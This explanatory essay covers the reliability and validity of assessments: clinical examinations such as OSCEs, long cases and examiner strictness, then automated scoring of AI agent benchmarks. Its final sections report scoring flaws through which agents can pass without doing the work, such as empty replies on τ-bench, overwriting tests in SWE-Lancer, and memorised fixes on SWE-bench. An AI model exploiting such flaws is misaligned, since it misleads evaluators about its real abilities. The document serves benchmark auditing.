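Real examinations can have much the same pattern of variances as the invented example. Michigan State University's medical students worked at six sites around the state and were assessed partly on interpreting electrocardiograms (ECGs), which are tracings of the heart's electrical activity. For each ECG, they gave a diagnosis and proposed the first steps in treatment. A different doctor graded the answers at each site, and the organisers worried that the grades were inconsistent.

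In *Sources of Measurement Error in an ECG Examination*, Solomon and Ferenchick had seven teachers grade ten students' answers on the same six tracings. The variances were 0.78 for students, 2.40 for student by tracing, zero for student by teacher and 1.28 for the residual. By the formula above, one tracing with one teacher would give a coefficient of 0.17. Removing all teacher and residual error would raise it to 0.25, while using ten tracings instead would raise it to 0.68. These estimates are rough because there were only ten students. The standard error for the student variance was 0.76, almost as large as the variance itself.

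The teachers had disagreed mostly about how to mark clearly wrong statements rather than omissions. Solomon and Ferenchick rewrote the instructions to deal with this and repeated the study with other tracings and some new teachers. The variance due to teachers' overall strictness fell from 0.47 to 0.24, but the variance from different students doing well on different tracings was 2.71, so the examination was hardly more reliable.

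They then removed the graders by having students choose answers from long lists. They also included two tracings of each of four heart problems, to find out whether students knew some problems better than others. If so, a student who recognised a problem once should have recognised it again. But students were about as inconsistent between two tracings of the same problem as between different problems, although the teachers had looked for classic examples. Solomon and Ferenchick found this puzzling. Part of the explanation may be that each of the 92 students read each tracing only once, so the analysis could not separate the effect of the tracing from lapses of attention and lucky guesses.

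Norman, Bordage and colleagues (2006) raised a more general doubt about case specificity. In their analysis, about 80% of the error variance came from differences in performance between questions within a case, and the candidate-by-question variance was more than five times the candidate-by-case variance. For example, a candidate might interpret a patient's blood tests correctly and then choose the wrong drug. They concluded that the best design was two or three questions per case. A Korean study, *Acceptability of the 8-case objective structured clinical examination of medical students*, also found most of the variance within cases. If these results hold elsewhere, "case specificity" is partly a misnomer and examiners should ask more than one question about each patient. But the remedy is still broader sampling, which more objective marking would not provide.

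### Reliability by hours of testing

Examining bodies have limited time, so the practical comparison is how reliable each format is for the same amount of testing time. Van der Vleuten and Schuwirth (2005) compiled reliability estimates for nine formats in *Assessing professional competence*. They note that testers often treat 0.80 as the minimum acceptable reliability, though a licensing examination needs more.

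The final column below is calculated from their one-hour figures using the Spearman–Brown formula. If a test has reliability r, a test k times as long has reliability kr / (1 + (k − 1)r), provided the added material is of the same kind. For example, doubling an hour of patient management problems raises reliability from 0.36 to 0.53.

| Format | One hour | Two hours | Hours needed for 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
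| Multiple-choice questions | 0.62 | 0.76 | 2.5 |
| Patient management problems | 0.36 | 0.53 | 7.1 |
| Short written cases with written answers | 0.32 | 0.49 | 8.5 |
| Oral examination on patient cases | 0.50 | 0.69 | 4.0 |
| Long case | 0.60 | 0.75 | 2.7 |
| OSCE | 0.54 | 0.69 | 3.4 |
| Mini-CEX: examiner watches the candidate with a real patient, then asks questions | 0.73 | 0.84 | 1.5 |
| Examiner scores videos from the doctor's own practice | 0.62 | 0.76 | 2.5 |
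| Standardised patients visit the doctor undetected | 0.61 | 0.76 | 2.6 |

The two kinds of written case are highly structured but have the lowest reliability, while the mini-CEX has the highest even though it depends on an examiner's judgement of a real consultation. Van der Vleuten and Schuwirth conclude that a test can be objective or reliable without being both. They say the OSCE improved on older examinations mainly because candidates met many patients and examiners in a short time, and much less because it was standardised.

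The table supports the general conclusion better than it supports any ranking, because Van der Vleuten and Schuwirth took each row from a single study and the studies had different designs. The halo effect may also make mini-CEX scores more consistent. *The sights and insights of examiners in objective structured clinical examinations*, a review of influences on examiners, describes this effect as a general impression of a candidate that influences every judgement that follows. A supervisor who thinks highly of a trainee might give good marks for one patient after another, so the marks would be consistent partly because the supervisor's opinion had stayed the same.

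### How many long cases would be enough?

In 2001 Wass and colleagues studied 214 candidates who took long cases in a medical school's final examination. For 79 of them, the researchers had ratings of two cases from two pairs of examiners. They used generalisability theory to project how reliable a longer examination would be. They estimated that it would need about ten cases, which would make it roughly as reliable as an OSCE of similar length. On this evidence, the main fault of the traditional format was that candidates saw only one or two patients.

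Other examinations with real patients have similar problems. In the "Hot Case" examination for intensive-care specialists in Australia and New Zealand, two examiners observe each candidate on two cases. *The reliability of the College of Intensive Care Medicine* reports a reliability of 0.42 for this examination and calculates that each candidate would need 11 cases for reliability to exceed 0.80. Differences between examiners accounted for only 3.5% of the variance in scores, so adding examiners would do little to improve reliability. The 3.5% may be too low, however, because the examiners could discuss a performance before settling their final scores.

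The same paper cites a reliability of 0.38 for one of the RACP's 60-minute long cases with two examiners. This is well below the 0.60 that van der Vleuten and Schuwirth give for an hour of long cases, perhaps because an hour can hold several shorter encounters. The RACP's reliability rose to 0.71 with two long cases and four short ones. The college kept the long case partly because examiners and trainees regard it as an authentic measure of competence, and partly because preparing for it is educational.

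Structure does affect the reliability of these examinations. *The reliability of long and short cases undertaken as practice* compared the real examination with 256 practice long cases that 59 RACP candidates took at work. The practice cases were less formal and their examiners had less training. A single long case had a reliability of 0.22 in practice and 0.36 in the examination. By the Spearman–Brown formula, reaching 0.80 would take about 14 practice cases but only about seven examination cases. But adding a second practice case would also have raised the reliability from 0.22 to 0.36, as much as the examination gained from its better-trained examiners and tighter structure.

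The OSCE often falls short of 0.80 too, despite its structure. Brannick, Erol-Korkmaz and Prewett (2011), in *A Systematic Review of the Reliability of Objective Structured Clinical Examination Scores*, combined 188 estimates from 39 studies and found an average reliability of 0.66 across stations. Reliability was higher in examinations with more stations, and in those with more examiners per station. But adding stations can leave little time for each. *Objective Structured Clinical Examinations (OSCEs), psychiatry and the Clinical assessment of Skills* describes an OSCE for surgical trainees that needed 38 stations to exceed 0.80 in three hours, which left four and a half minutes per station. Such short stations strengthen Gleeson's objection to splitting up a consultation.

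### Checklists and global ratings

An OSCE examiner can fill in a checklist or give a global rating, which is a judgement of how well the candidate handled the consultation as a whole. Checklists look more objective, so one might expect them to be more reliable.

According to van der Vleuten and colleagues, researchers found that the two kinds of score were strongly correlated. Examiners agreed with one another slightly less when they gave global ratings, but a candidate's global ratings were more consistent from station to station, and this gain was larger than the loss in agreement. Global ratings also distinguished better between levels of expertise. Van der Vleuten and colleagues take this as a sign that expert judgement can add information to a score as well as error.

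One plausible reason is that a checklist rewards thoroughness on a particular case. An experienced doctor may recognise migraine after four good questions and lose points for skipping the six unnecessary ones, while a nervous student can ask all ten without understanding the answers. When van der Vleuten and colleagues introduced OSCEs at their school, students immediately began memorising the checklists, and their performances became trivial.

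However, consistent scores across stations don't prove that global ratings measure clinical skill. If a confident voice impresses every examiner, a candidate who sounds confident will do well at every station. Global ratings also distinguish beginners from experts better, which makes confidence less likely to be the whole explanation. But that doesn't rule it out, since experts are usually more confident too.

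### Hawks and doves

The generalisability formula above doesn't include the strictness of examiners. If the same examiners mark everyone, a strict one lowers all the scores but doesn't change the order of the candidates. Large examinations rarely work that way, because hundreds of candidates have to sit them in different rooms, on different days or in different cities. A candidate's score can then depend on whether they get strict examiners, whom doctors call hawks, or lenient ones, whom they call doves.

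*Assessment of examiner leniency and stringency ('hawk-dove effect')* (McManus, Thompson and Mollon, 2006) measured how much examiners differed in leniency in PACES, a clinical examination for British physicians. Two examiners watch each encounter and mark it without conferring, so any difference in their marks must come from the examiners. If A has examined with B, and B with C, a statistician can also compare A with C through B, even if those two have never examined together. The study applied this method to 142,030 marks that 1,259 examiners had given to 10,145 candidates.

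Candidates accounted for 87% of the variance, examiners' strictness for 12% and stations for 1%. These percentages cover only average differences and leave out the candidate-by-case variance that dominated the ECG study, so they don't contradict the research on case specificity. If scores had been adjusted for strictness, 2.6% of candidates would have passed instead of failing and 1.5% would have failed instead of passing. Together they make up about 4% of candidates, or some 400 people.

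In some examinations the effect is much larger. *Inter-rater reliability in clinical assessments* cites a 2008 study of an OSCE on communication skills, in which examiners' strictness accounted for 44% of the variance in scores and students' ability for only 10.3%. The reformers' complaint about subjective examiners would have been fully justified in that examination.

In 2019, Keele University's medical school in England held its third-year OSCE in four parallel circuits, each run once in the morning and once in the afternoon. Each of the 113 students met one of eight groups of trained examiners. In *Measuring the Effect of Examiner Variability*, Yeates, Moult and colleagues (2021) filmed several students and asked examiners from every group to score the same videos, so that the groups could be compared. They estimated that students of equal ability would average 18.6 out of 27 with the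 strictest group and 20.5 with the most lenient. The gap was 1.3 times the standard deviation of the students' ability.

Adjusting for examiners' strictness changed the pass-or-fail result for between 0.9% and 15.9% of students, depending on the pass mark. The median across the pass marks that Yeates and colleagues tried was 5.3%. Without the shared videos, the school could not have told whether a group's low scores came from strict examiners or weak students.

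Training reduces these differences but doesn't eliminate them. *Determining the influence of different linking patterns*, a 2022 study of the video method, reports that decades of research have found large differences between examiners despite efforts to train them. Peh and colleagues note that examining bodies also have to monitor whether examiners' strictness drifts. Schuwirth and van der Vleuten write that some examiners are reluctant to voice concerns about a candidate because they want to avoid the consequences. McManus and colleagues suggest pairing strict examiners with lenient ones, which they consider easier to justify than adjusting marks afterwards.

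Standardisation is valuable here because every candidate faces the same cases, a benefit that has little to do with how many cases there are. The Keele stations differed in difficulty even more than the examiners differed in strictness, with adjusted average scores from 16.6 to 21.9 out of 27. This gave no student an advantage, because everyone took all 12 stations. In a traditional long case, candidates see different patients, so some may get a harder case than others.

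## Did simulated examinations predict how clinicians treat real patients?

Even a reliable simulated examination may not predict how clinicians perform at work. Kane's followers call the inference from test scores to real work extrapolation. Researchers have tested it by scoring the same clinicians in simulation and at work, and by following candidates for years to see which of them patients complained about or regulators disciplined. The results range from no relationship to a fairly strong one, and some of this variation comes from poor measurement of real work.

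### The same doctors in simulation and on shift

In *Simulation versus real-world performance* (2019), Weersink, Hall and colleagues studied emergency medicine residents at Queen's University in Canada. The residents took up to two simulated examinations, each with two patients who needed resuscitation and actors playing the nurse and respiratory technologist. Supervising physicians also assessed the residents during real resuscitations in the emergency department, using the same form as in the examinations. The main score on the form was how far the assessor would trust the resident to manage such a patient unsupervised.

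Residents' average scores in the two settings correlated at 0.63, on a scale from −1 to 1, so the two sets of scores shared about 40% of their variance (0.63 squared). But only 17 residents had enough data, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, running from about 0.2 (a weak relationship) to 0.85 (a very strong one).

Weersink and colleagues excluded another 11 residents because of missing data. Residents and their supervisors chose which real cases to assess and may have favoured those that went well, which could explain why average scores were higher at work (4.19) than in simulation (3.34). The residents also ranged from first to fifth year. If experience improves performance in both settings, the scores would correlate even if the simulator couldn't distinguish between residents in the same year.

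Assessors' written comments suggest that they focused on different skills in the two settings. In simulation, they commented on specific actions, such as pacing the patient's heart earlier. In the workplace, they wrote more about leadership and about dealing with nurses, families and junior colleagues. Weersink and colleagues recommend using both kinds of assessment for important decisions about a resident's progress.

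### A practical examination that actors replaced

The Australian Physiotherapy Council assesses physiotherapists who trained abroad. Until 2018, each candidate treated three real hospital patients, one with a heart or lung condition, one with a neurological condition and one with a musculoskeletal condition, while two assessors watched. Hospitals supplied whichever patients were available that day. The council wanted to replace the patients with actors but keep the human assessors. It tested the change in a crossover trial, in which every candidate took both kinds of assessment in random order.

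*Simulation-based clinical assessment identifies threshold competence to practise physiotherapy in Australia* (Moss, Barnett-Harris and colleagues, 2022) reports a pilot with 25 candidates and a larger study with 144. In the pilot, scores with actors and with real patients correlated at 0.51, so they shared about a quarter of their variance. The odds of passing with a real patient were 7.9 times as high for candidates who had passed the matching simulation as for those who had failed it. In the larger study, the correlation was only 0.28, with 8% of the variance shared, and the odds were 2.0 times as high. The correlation was clearest for musculoskeletal patients (0.43) and was not statistically significant in the other two clinical areas.

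If scores follow a normal distribution and the correlation is 0.51, the candidate with the higher simulation score in a randomly chosen pair would also do better with a real patient about two-thirds of the time. With a correlation of 0.28, this would happen 59% of the time. Guessing would be right half the time.

In the larger study, the pass-or-fail results matched for 58.3% of candidates. The pass rates were 55.6% with real patients and 44.4% with actors, so two completely unrelated tests would have matched for about 49%. Together, the three percentages imply these numbers of candidates:

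| | Passed with an actor | Failed with an actor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed with a real patient | 42 | 38 |
| Failed with a real patient | 22 | 42 |

About two-thirds of the candidates who failed with a real patient also failed the simulation, but so did nearly half of those who passed with a real patient. Moss and colleagues conclude that simulation can identify candidates who are competent to practise. The larger study only weakly supports that conclusion if we treat the result with the real patient as correct.

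Clinicians' performance varies from case to case, and each candidate in the physiotherapy trial met only one real patient. The weak correlation between scores with the actor and scores with the real patient therefore shouldn't be attributed to simulation alone. The trial didn't compare two real patients in the same area of practice. The single long cases in the Australasian physicians' examination had a reliability of 0.36, so scores on two of them would correlate at about 0.36. If the physiotherapists' assessments were similarly reliable, scores with a second real patient would have predicted scores with the first only slightly better than scores with the actor did. The trial can't confirm this, but it suggests that scores in the old examination may have varied nearly as much between two real patients as between a real patient and an actor.

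The council has used only simulated assessments since April 2019. Moss and colleagues report that candidates' waiting times have fallen from over a year to under two months, and that hospitals no longer have to find patients.

### When the measure of real work is poor

The usual formula for the effect of random error on a correlation is:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the simulation score × reliability of the workplace score)

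Among 49 paramedic trainees, scores in simulated and real emergencies correlated at 0.37. The scores had a reliability of 0.55 in simulation and 0.49 at work. Dividing 0.37 by the square root of the product of these reliabilities gives about 0.7, an estimate of what the correlation would be if both kinds of performance were measured perfectly.

The corrected figure is easy to misuse because an examining body has to base its decisions on actual simulation scores, which contain measurement error. It should therefore correct only for the poor measurement of real work, which gives 0.37/√0.49, or about 0.53. To get closer to the fully corrected figure, it would have to lengthen the simulated examination.

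Poor measurement could explain the mixed results of a recent simulator for emergency physicians. In *Development and evaluation of a technology-enhanced simulation to measure physician decision making*, Mohan, Switzer and colleagues (2026) studied physicians at western Pennsylvania hospitals that lack a specialised trauma centre. These physicians have to decide which injured patients to transfer to one. The online simulator gave each physician up to 26 trauma cases, half of them severe, in 45 minutes. Vital signs changed every ten seconds, and severely injured patients could deteriorate and die if the physician did nothing.

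Mohan and colleagues compared each physician's decisions with hospital records from nearly four years of practice. They calculated two quantities from signal detection theory, a method for analysing yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty:

- sensitivity = ln(hit rate / miss rate) − ln(false alarm rate / correct rejection rate)
- threshold = ln(correct rejection rate / false alarm rate)

A hit is the transfer of a severely injured patient, and a false alarm is the transfer of one with minor injuries. Sensitivity measures how well a physician distinguishes between the two groups. A higher threshold means the physician is more reluctant to transfer anyone. In the simulator, physicians transferred 84% of severely injured patients and 37% of those with minor injuries. A physician with exactly those rates would have a sensitivity of ln(0.84/0.16) − ln(0.37/0.63), or about 2.2, and a threshold of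 about 0.5.

Physicians' decisions in the simulator were consistent, with reliabilities of 0.80 to 0.86. But among the 38 physicians with usable records, sensitivity in the simulator did not correlate with sensitivity in practice. The correlation was 0.46 among those who saw at least ten severely injured patients a year, and −0.26 among the rest, which was not statistically different from zero.

We would expect this pattern if the simulator worked and the records covered too few patients. A physician who sees four severe injuries a year may have a good or bad record by luck. Mohan and colleagues also raise the possibility that the simulator misses real differences among physicians with few such patients. Their data can't show which explanation is right. They recruited fewer physicians than planned, and the confidence intervals for the two groups (0.07 to 0.76 and −0.87 to 0.50) overlap widely,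 so even the difference between the groups is uncertain. They do not consider the simulator ready to replace workplace assessment.

The distinction matters to examiners because workplace records provide the least evidence about physicians who rarely see severe injuries. A simulator would be most useful for assessing these physicians, but it is also hardest to validate on them.

### What clinicians can do and what they do

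Physicians' transfer thresholds in the simulator did not correlate with their thresholds in practice in either group. The median threshold was also much higher in practice (3.38) than in the simulator (0.47). In practice, the median physician saw nine severely injured patients a year and transferred two. Half of the simulator's trauma patients were severely injured, compared with fewer than one in 50 of the injured patients a typical participant treated at work, which may have made physicians quicker to suspect a severe injury in the simulator. Transfers were also much easier to arrange in the simulator, and Mohan and colleagues suspect that this distorted the measurement.

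A much older Dutch experiment tested doctors on the same cases under different circumstances. For *Does competence of general practitioners predict their performance?* (1991), Rethans, Sturmans and colleagues sent standardised patients to general practitioners' surgeries during normal hours. The doctors had consented to such visits more than a year earlier but detected none of the standardised patients, who presented with a headache, diarrhoea, shoulder pain or diabetes. About five months later, 34 of the doctors came to the medical school and saw the same four cases, played by different people. The researchers asked the doctors to do their best and gave them as much time as they liked.

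In the test, the doctors took more of the actions that the researchers counted than they did in their own surgeries, and their total scores were 49% higher. They also spent 56 minutes on the four patients instead of 39. The increase in scores varied so much between doctors that the correlation between the two total scores was −0.04, so a doctor's thoroughness in the test did not help predict their thoroughness at work.

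Rethans and colleagues found a correlation of 0.45 between examination and practice when they scored the doctors on efficiency per minute, with efficiency defined as the proportion of a doctor's actions that national standards classed as essential. They concluded that an examination can predict practice if it takes efficiency and time into account. However, consultation time alone correlated at 0.49 and efficiency alone at only 0.08, so the test seems to have identified which doctors work quickly but not which ones concentrate on essentials.

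Only 31% of the invited doctors agreed to take part, and four cases per doctor are too few to rank them reliably in either setting. Random error could therefore hide a moderate relationship, but it could not explain why the doctors did more of nearly everything in the test.

Researchers call such a difference the know-do gap. *Tuberculosis detection and the challenges of integrated care in rural China* (Sylvia, Xue and colleagues, 2017) measured it with standardised patients who described a fever and a cough lasting two to three weeks. In 274 unannounced visits, clinicians managed 41% of these patients correctly, even though any referral, chest X-ray or sputum test counted as correct. When interviewers acted out the same case to test clinicians' knowledge, the rate of correct management was 45 percentage points higher and the rate of antibiotic prescribing was 24 points lower.

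Money is one likely influence, because a clinician who earns from selling drugs has a reason to prescribe them to a paying patient but not to an interviewer. Tiredness and a full waiting room may matter too. A simulator could include a queue of patients, but the clinician's income would be harder to reproduce. Sylvia and colleagues tested only a first visit for one disease, so the gap may be smaller for other conditions.

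If everyone's performance falls by the same amount at work, an examining body can still use the examination to choose the better of two candidates. But the result can't show that the better one is good enough, because the pass mark refers to a standard of care that neither may deliver in practice.

### Complaints and disciplinary action

Regulators' records capture only the problems that someone reported, but they cover whole careers, whereas workplace assessments cover a few cases or a few years. Tamblyn, Abrahamowicz and colleagues (2007), in *Physician Scores on a National Clinical Skills Examination as Predictors of Complaints*, followed 3,424 physicians who took Canada's clinical skills examination between 1993 and 1996 and later practised in Ontario or Quebec. The examination was a 20-case OSCE with standardised patients and physician examiners. By 2005, regulators had investigated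 and upheld 696 complaints against these physicians.

Physicians in the lowest quarter for communication scores had 4.26 upheld complaints per 100 years of practice, compared with 2.92, 2.68 and 2.51 in the other three quarters. Most of the difference is between the bottom quarter and the rest, but the test for a nonlinear relationship was not significant, so the risk may decline steadily as scores rise. If that pattern is real, a simulated examination may identify the candidates likely to draw complaints, which is mainly what a licensing body needs, even if it does not rank competent candidates well.

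The examination's scores for gathering information and solving problems did not predict complaints, not even those about the quality of care, but a written test of clinical decisions did. A fall of two standard deviations in the written score went with 51% more complaints, while the same fall in the communication score went with 38% more. The written test concentrated on decisions where doctors tend to make harmful mistakes, and Tamblyn and colleagues suggest choosing simulated cases in the same way. The communication score still improved the prediction after the researchers allowed for the written score, so the OSCE added information that the written test lacked. It did so even though examiners had assessed communication in only three or four cases, with a reliability of about 0.41.

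The Canadian cohort had an unusual advantage for research. The examination was new, and 52 physicians who never passed it received licences anyway during the transition. Normally, those who fail never practise independently, and nobody finds out how they would have treated patients. Statisticians call the result range restriction. If r is the correlation among all candidates, and u is the standard deviation of scores among those who passed divided by that among all candidates, the correlation among those who passed is:

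ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

If scores follow a normal distribution, r is 0.51 and only the top half of candidates pass, then u is about 0.60 and the correlation among those who passed is only 0.34. The examination is no worse, but the researcher sees only the candidates who passed, and their scores vary less than those of the whole group.

Range restriction also affects the largest study of CCS, the simulated cases in Step 3. *An Examination of the Associations Among USMLE Step 3 Scores* (2022) covers 275,392 physicians who passed Step 3 between 2000 and 2017 and became board-certified. After allowing for other USMLE scores, a CCS score one standard deviation higher was associated with 11% lower odds of later disciplinary action by a state medical board. The same increase was associated with 17% lower odds for the multiple-choice score and 23% lower odds for the total Step 3 score.

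These are small differences for any individual. If boards disciplined ten in every 1,000 physicians with average scores, they would discipline about 8.9 in every 1,000 who scored one standard deviation higher on CCS, and 8.3 in every 1,000 who scored one standard deviation higher on multiple choice. With so many physicians, even a weak relationship is detectable. The result is evidence that CCS scores are related to something that matters in practice, but it is no reason to prefer the simulator to the cheaper multiple-choice questions. Disciplinary action is also a crude measure of the skill that CCS is meant to test, because boards act on many kinds of problematic behaviour and may never notice a doctor who regularly orders the wrong tests.

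Patients' health would be a better outcome to measure, but there is less evidence about it. USMLE's *New Study* (2023) describes an analysis of nearly 200,000 hospital stays in Pennsylvania under more than 1,750 physicians. Patients whose physicians had done better across the USMLE series were less likely to die in hospital and went home sooner. The analysis combined the examinations, so it can't show how much of the relationship is due to the simulated cases.

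Researchers pooled 33 studies of simulation scores published by early 2013. The scores had an average correlation of 0.51 with how clinicians behaved when treating patients, and 0.24 with what happened to those patients. Only five studies contributed to the second figure, and its confidence interval included zero. A weaker correlation with patients' outcomes is to be expected, since outcomes also depend on how sick the patient is and whether colleagues step in. The studies best supported replacing workplace assessment with simulation for selected procedural skills, which is a much narrower use than licensing a doctor.

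### Training people and measuring them

Supporters of simulators often point to evidence that clinicians learn from them. *Competency-based simulation training for procedural skills* (Vermylen, Cohen and Cook, 2025) reviewed simulation courses that require trainees to reach a set standard. These courses improved skills much more than other simulation courses and had small favourable effects on behaviour in practice and on patients.

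This evidence is about averages. If a course raises every trainee's success rate with real patients by ten percentage points, their simulator scores may still not predict which of them will do best on the ward. An examination could also rank trainees accurately without teaching them anything. To validate a simulator as a test, researchers need each person's score and that same person's later performance.

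*Validation status of definitive airway management simulators*, a 2026 review, describes two studies of simulators for putting breathing tubes into newborn babies. Trainees improved on the simulators, but neither study could show that simulator performance predicted performance with patients. In dentistry, *Do Pre‐Clinical Summative Assessments Predict a Student's Clinical Performance?* (2025) compared students' earlier test results with their later work on patients in three disciplines. Written theory scores correlated weakly with clinical performance in all three, but simulation scores did so only in restorative dentistry, where students had spent the most time both on simulators and with patients.

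## Does automatic scoring judge an agent's work correctly?

The first inference in Kane's chain leads from a performance to a score. Software removes one source of error at this step because it applies the same rule to every candidate, whereas examiners differ in strictness. But the rule may pass bad work or fail good work, and the software will then repeat the mistake for every agent that does the same thing.

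Developers of agent tests commonly score an agent's work with programs that check the final state of the task environment, with software tests, or with language models that grade it against a rubric.

### Checks of the final state

τ-bench's database comparison is a check of this kind. Such a check misses whatever the designers didn't think to include. *Back to Basics* (2026), a paper on agents that use websites, gives a simple example, a check on joining a meeting that passed without the meeting's passcode.

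State checks can also mark successful work as a failure. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, examined 150 attempts that five benchmarks had marked as failures. Two language models reviewed the recorded screens and actions, and human reviewers checked every case where the models disagreed, plus a sample of the rest. The researchers found that 15.3% of the verdicts were wrong (95% confidence interval 10.4% to 22.0%). In 10.7% of the attempts, the agent had done the task. In another 4.7%, the task was impossible. One such task was to report the battery level of a simulated computer that had no battery data.

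Eight of 57 recorded failures on OSWorld, which inspects the files and settings of a simulated desktop, were valid solutions that the checker didn't recognise. But Dong and colleagues found no wrong verdicts among 24 failures on WorkArena, which checks records in business software. Checking the final state may therefore work well when designers can specify every acceptable outcome, though 24 cases are too few to rule out an error rate of several per cent. The study examined only failures, so it didn't measure how often bad work passed.

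### Software tests

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from open-source Python projects. An agent receives a description of a bug and the code as it stood before developers fixed it, and writes a patch (a set of changes to the code). A program then runs two groups of tests that the agent has not seen. The first group fails on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed. The second group passes on the old code and is run again to check that the patch hasn't broken anything else.

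The projects' developers wrote these tests to check their own fixes, so another correct fix may fail them. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a problem that asks for type information to appear in diagrams. The tests import a function named get_annotation, which is not in the problem description, so a correct solution without a function of that name fails. In another problem, the tests cover three bugs that the original patch fixed, but the description mentions only one.

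Tests can also be too lenient. In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) investigated this on DeepSWE, a coding benchmark with handwritten tests meant to accept any working solution. They took each reference solution, removed one block of changes at a time and ran the tests on the incomplete patch that remained. On 36 of 106 tasks, at least one incomplete patch still got full marks. Zhang and colleagues consider DeepSWE's tests the strongest scoring programs they examined.

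### Language models as graders

Neither method can easily grade an essay or a research report, so some benchmarks have a language model grade the work using a rubric, a list of what a good answer contains. MCP-Atlas, a benchmark for agents that use tools, uses one model to grade all 500 of its tasks by comparing each answer with a list of factual claims.

Zhang and colleagues gave this grader answers whose correct marks they already knew. It rejected a correct paraphrase on 47 tasks. Its instructions allow numbers to be off by up to 5%, but it failed numbers that were 4% off on 100 tasks and passed numbers that were 6% off on 40. The verdict changed on 72 tasks when they submitted the same answer twice, even at the setting meant to minimise randomness. A model grader can therefore bring back some of the inconsistency that automation was supposed to remove.

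Model graders tend to do better on narrow questions. In *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a model gave the same label as human graders on 96.86% of 732 rubric items. In *Agent-ValueBench* (2026), a model and human graders agreed on 91.8% of 1,080 items. Their most common disagreement was over criteria that the model gave full marks but the humans considered only partly met.

Such percentages can overstate how well graders agree, since two graders who pass nearly everything will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this, with 0 meaning chance agreement and 1 meaning perfect agreement. *ClawTrack* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.851 between a model and human experts who used a detailed rubric, and 0.874 among the experts themselves. As with an OSCE checklist, however, consistent marking doesn't show that the rubric contains the right items.

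### The audit of 2025

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) divides such faults into failures of task validity and failures of outcome validity. A test has task validity if an agent can succeed at the task if and only if it has the ability being tested. It has outcome validity if the scoring program reports success exactly when the agent has succeeded. A test lacks task validity if an agent can succeed by finding the answer key, and it lacks outcome validity if the scoring program accepts a wrong patch.

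Ten popular benchmarks were assessed using a checklist based on the distinction between task validity and outcome validity. Seven had faults in task validity, seven had faults in outcome validity, and all ten had shortcomings in how their results were reported.

The best-known scoring fault was in τ-bench, which deliberately included impossible requests, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, to test whether agents would refuse them. These made up 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. The correct outcome for these requests was an unchanged database, so an agent that sent only empty replies passed them all. It scored 38% on the airline tasks, higher than an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o model. Anyone reading the conversations would have seen that it had done nothing.

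| Benchmark | Fault | Size of the error |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline | Empty replies pass the impossible tasks | An agent that does nothing scores 38% |
| τ-bench, airline | Some tasks only search the agent's messages for text from the database | An agent that also prints the whole database scores 40% |
| SWE-Lancer (coding) | Agents can overwrite the tests | An agent that solves nothing can score 100% |
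| KernelBench (code for graphics processors) | Tests vary the numbers in the input but not its shape or memory layout | Share of correct programs overstated by 31 points |
| WebArena (websites) | Checks ignore extra text, and a model grader accepts empty replies | Scores overstated by 1.4–5.2% |
| OSWorld, browser tasks | Websites changed after the benchmark's release | One agent's score understated by 28 points |

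The 31 points for KernelBench and the 28 for OSWorld come from work that AI systems had produced, whereas the 38% for τ-bench is what a useless agent could get. That doesn't mean every other agent's score was 38 points too high, because an agent that looked up the ticket, read the policy and refused had earned its mark. But the score can't distinguish this agent from one that crashed.

Zhu and colleagues also used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark. Its scoring program had counted one type of database attack as successful if a certain command appeared in the log, whether or not the command had run. This flaw alone had inflated scores by 32.5 percentage points. Other developers have since used the checklist. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) applies it to its own benchmark and acknowledges that the benchmark lacks a comparison with human researchers.

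### What was corrected, and what auditors found in 2026

The page *τ-bench (airline, original)* on Princeton University's agent leaderboard lists known faults in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks. A companion page, *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, gives examples, including answer keys with the wrong passenger details and others that required the agent to cancel flights against the airline's policy. An agent that followed the policy would have failed those tasks. Princeton now offers a subset of 26 tasks without these problems.

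Sierra, the company behind Yao and colleagues' benchmark, included many corrections in the March 2026 version. Many came from an outside audit by Amazon, and some from Anthropic.

Even after these corrections, the scoring still seems to have given credit for doing nothing. In November 2026, Zhang and colleagues audited 146 airline and banking tasks (Sierra had introduced the banking tasks in the March release). For each task, the auditors ran the reference solution, a run that did nothing, and nearly correct runs that skipped a required step or got one value slightly wrong.

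- On 89 tasks the program gave the right verdict every time.
- On 33 tasks it failed the run that did nothing but accepted at least one near miss. On average it caught only 53% of them.
- On 24 tasks, all for the airline, the reference solution changed nothing in the database. On 23 of these, doing nothing got full marks.

Even a better database comparison can't distinguish a correct refusal from a crash, because both leave identical databases. Telling them apart requires reading the conversation. The benchmark already includes statements about the conversation that a model grader could check, but none of the tasks counts them towards the score.

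Coding benchmarks have had a similar history. In 2024 OpenAI had three engineers review each candidate problem for SWE-bench Verified and removed those with unfair tests. In February 2026 OpenAI reported a second audit, of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and 59.4% had serious faults. This rate doesn't apply to the other 362 problems, since OpenAI had picked problems that were hard for a strong model. Even if all 362 were sound, the 82 faulty problems would make up 16% of the benchmark. Epoch AI, a research group, had earlier been confident that the share of faulty problems was between 5% and 10%.

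OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the benchmark's 731 tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 27.4% of the tasks to be broken, while panels of five engineers put the figure at 34.1%. *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, a post by an outside auditor, estimates that 15–24% of the tasks are unsolvable. This category is narrower than "broken" because it excludes tasks whose tests are too easy to pass.

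The best models had passed 80.3% of the tasks on SWE-Bench Pro. If 27.4% of the tasks were broken, only 72.6% were sound, so these models must have passed some of the broken ones. Lenient tests could explain some of these passes, and memorization could explain others. OpenAI found that every leading model it tested on SWE-bench Verified could reproduce the original fix or details of the problem statement for some tasks. A model that has memorized the developers' fix can pass a test that requires a function name the task never states, even though a model that solves the problem from scratch would fail it.

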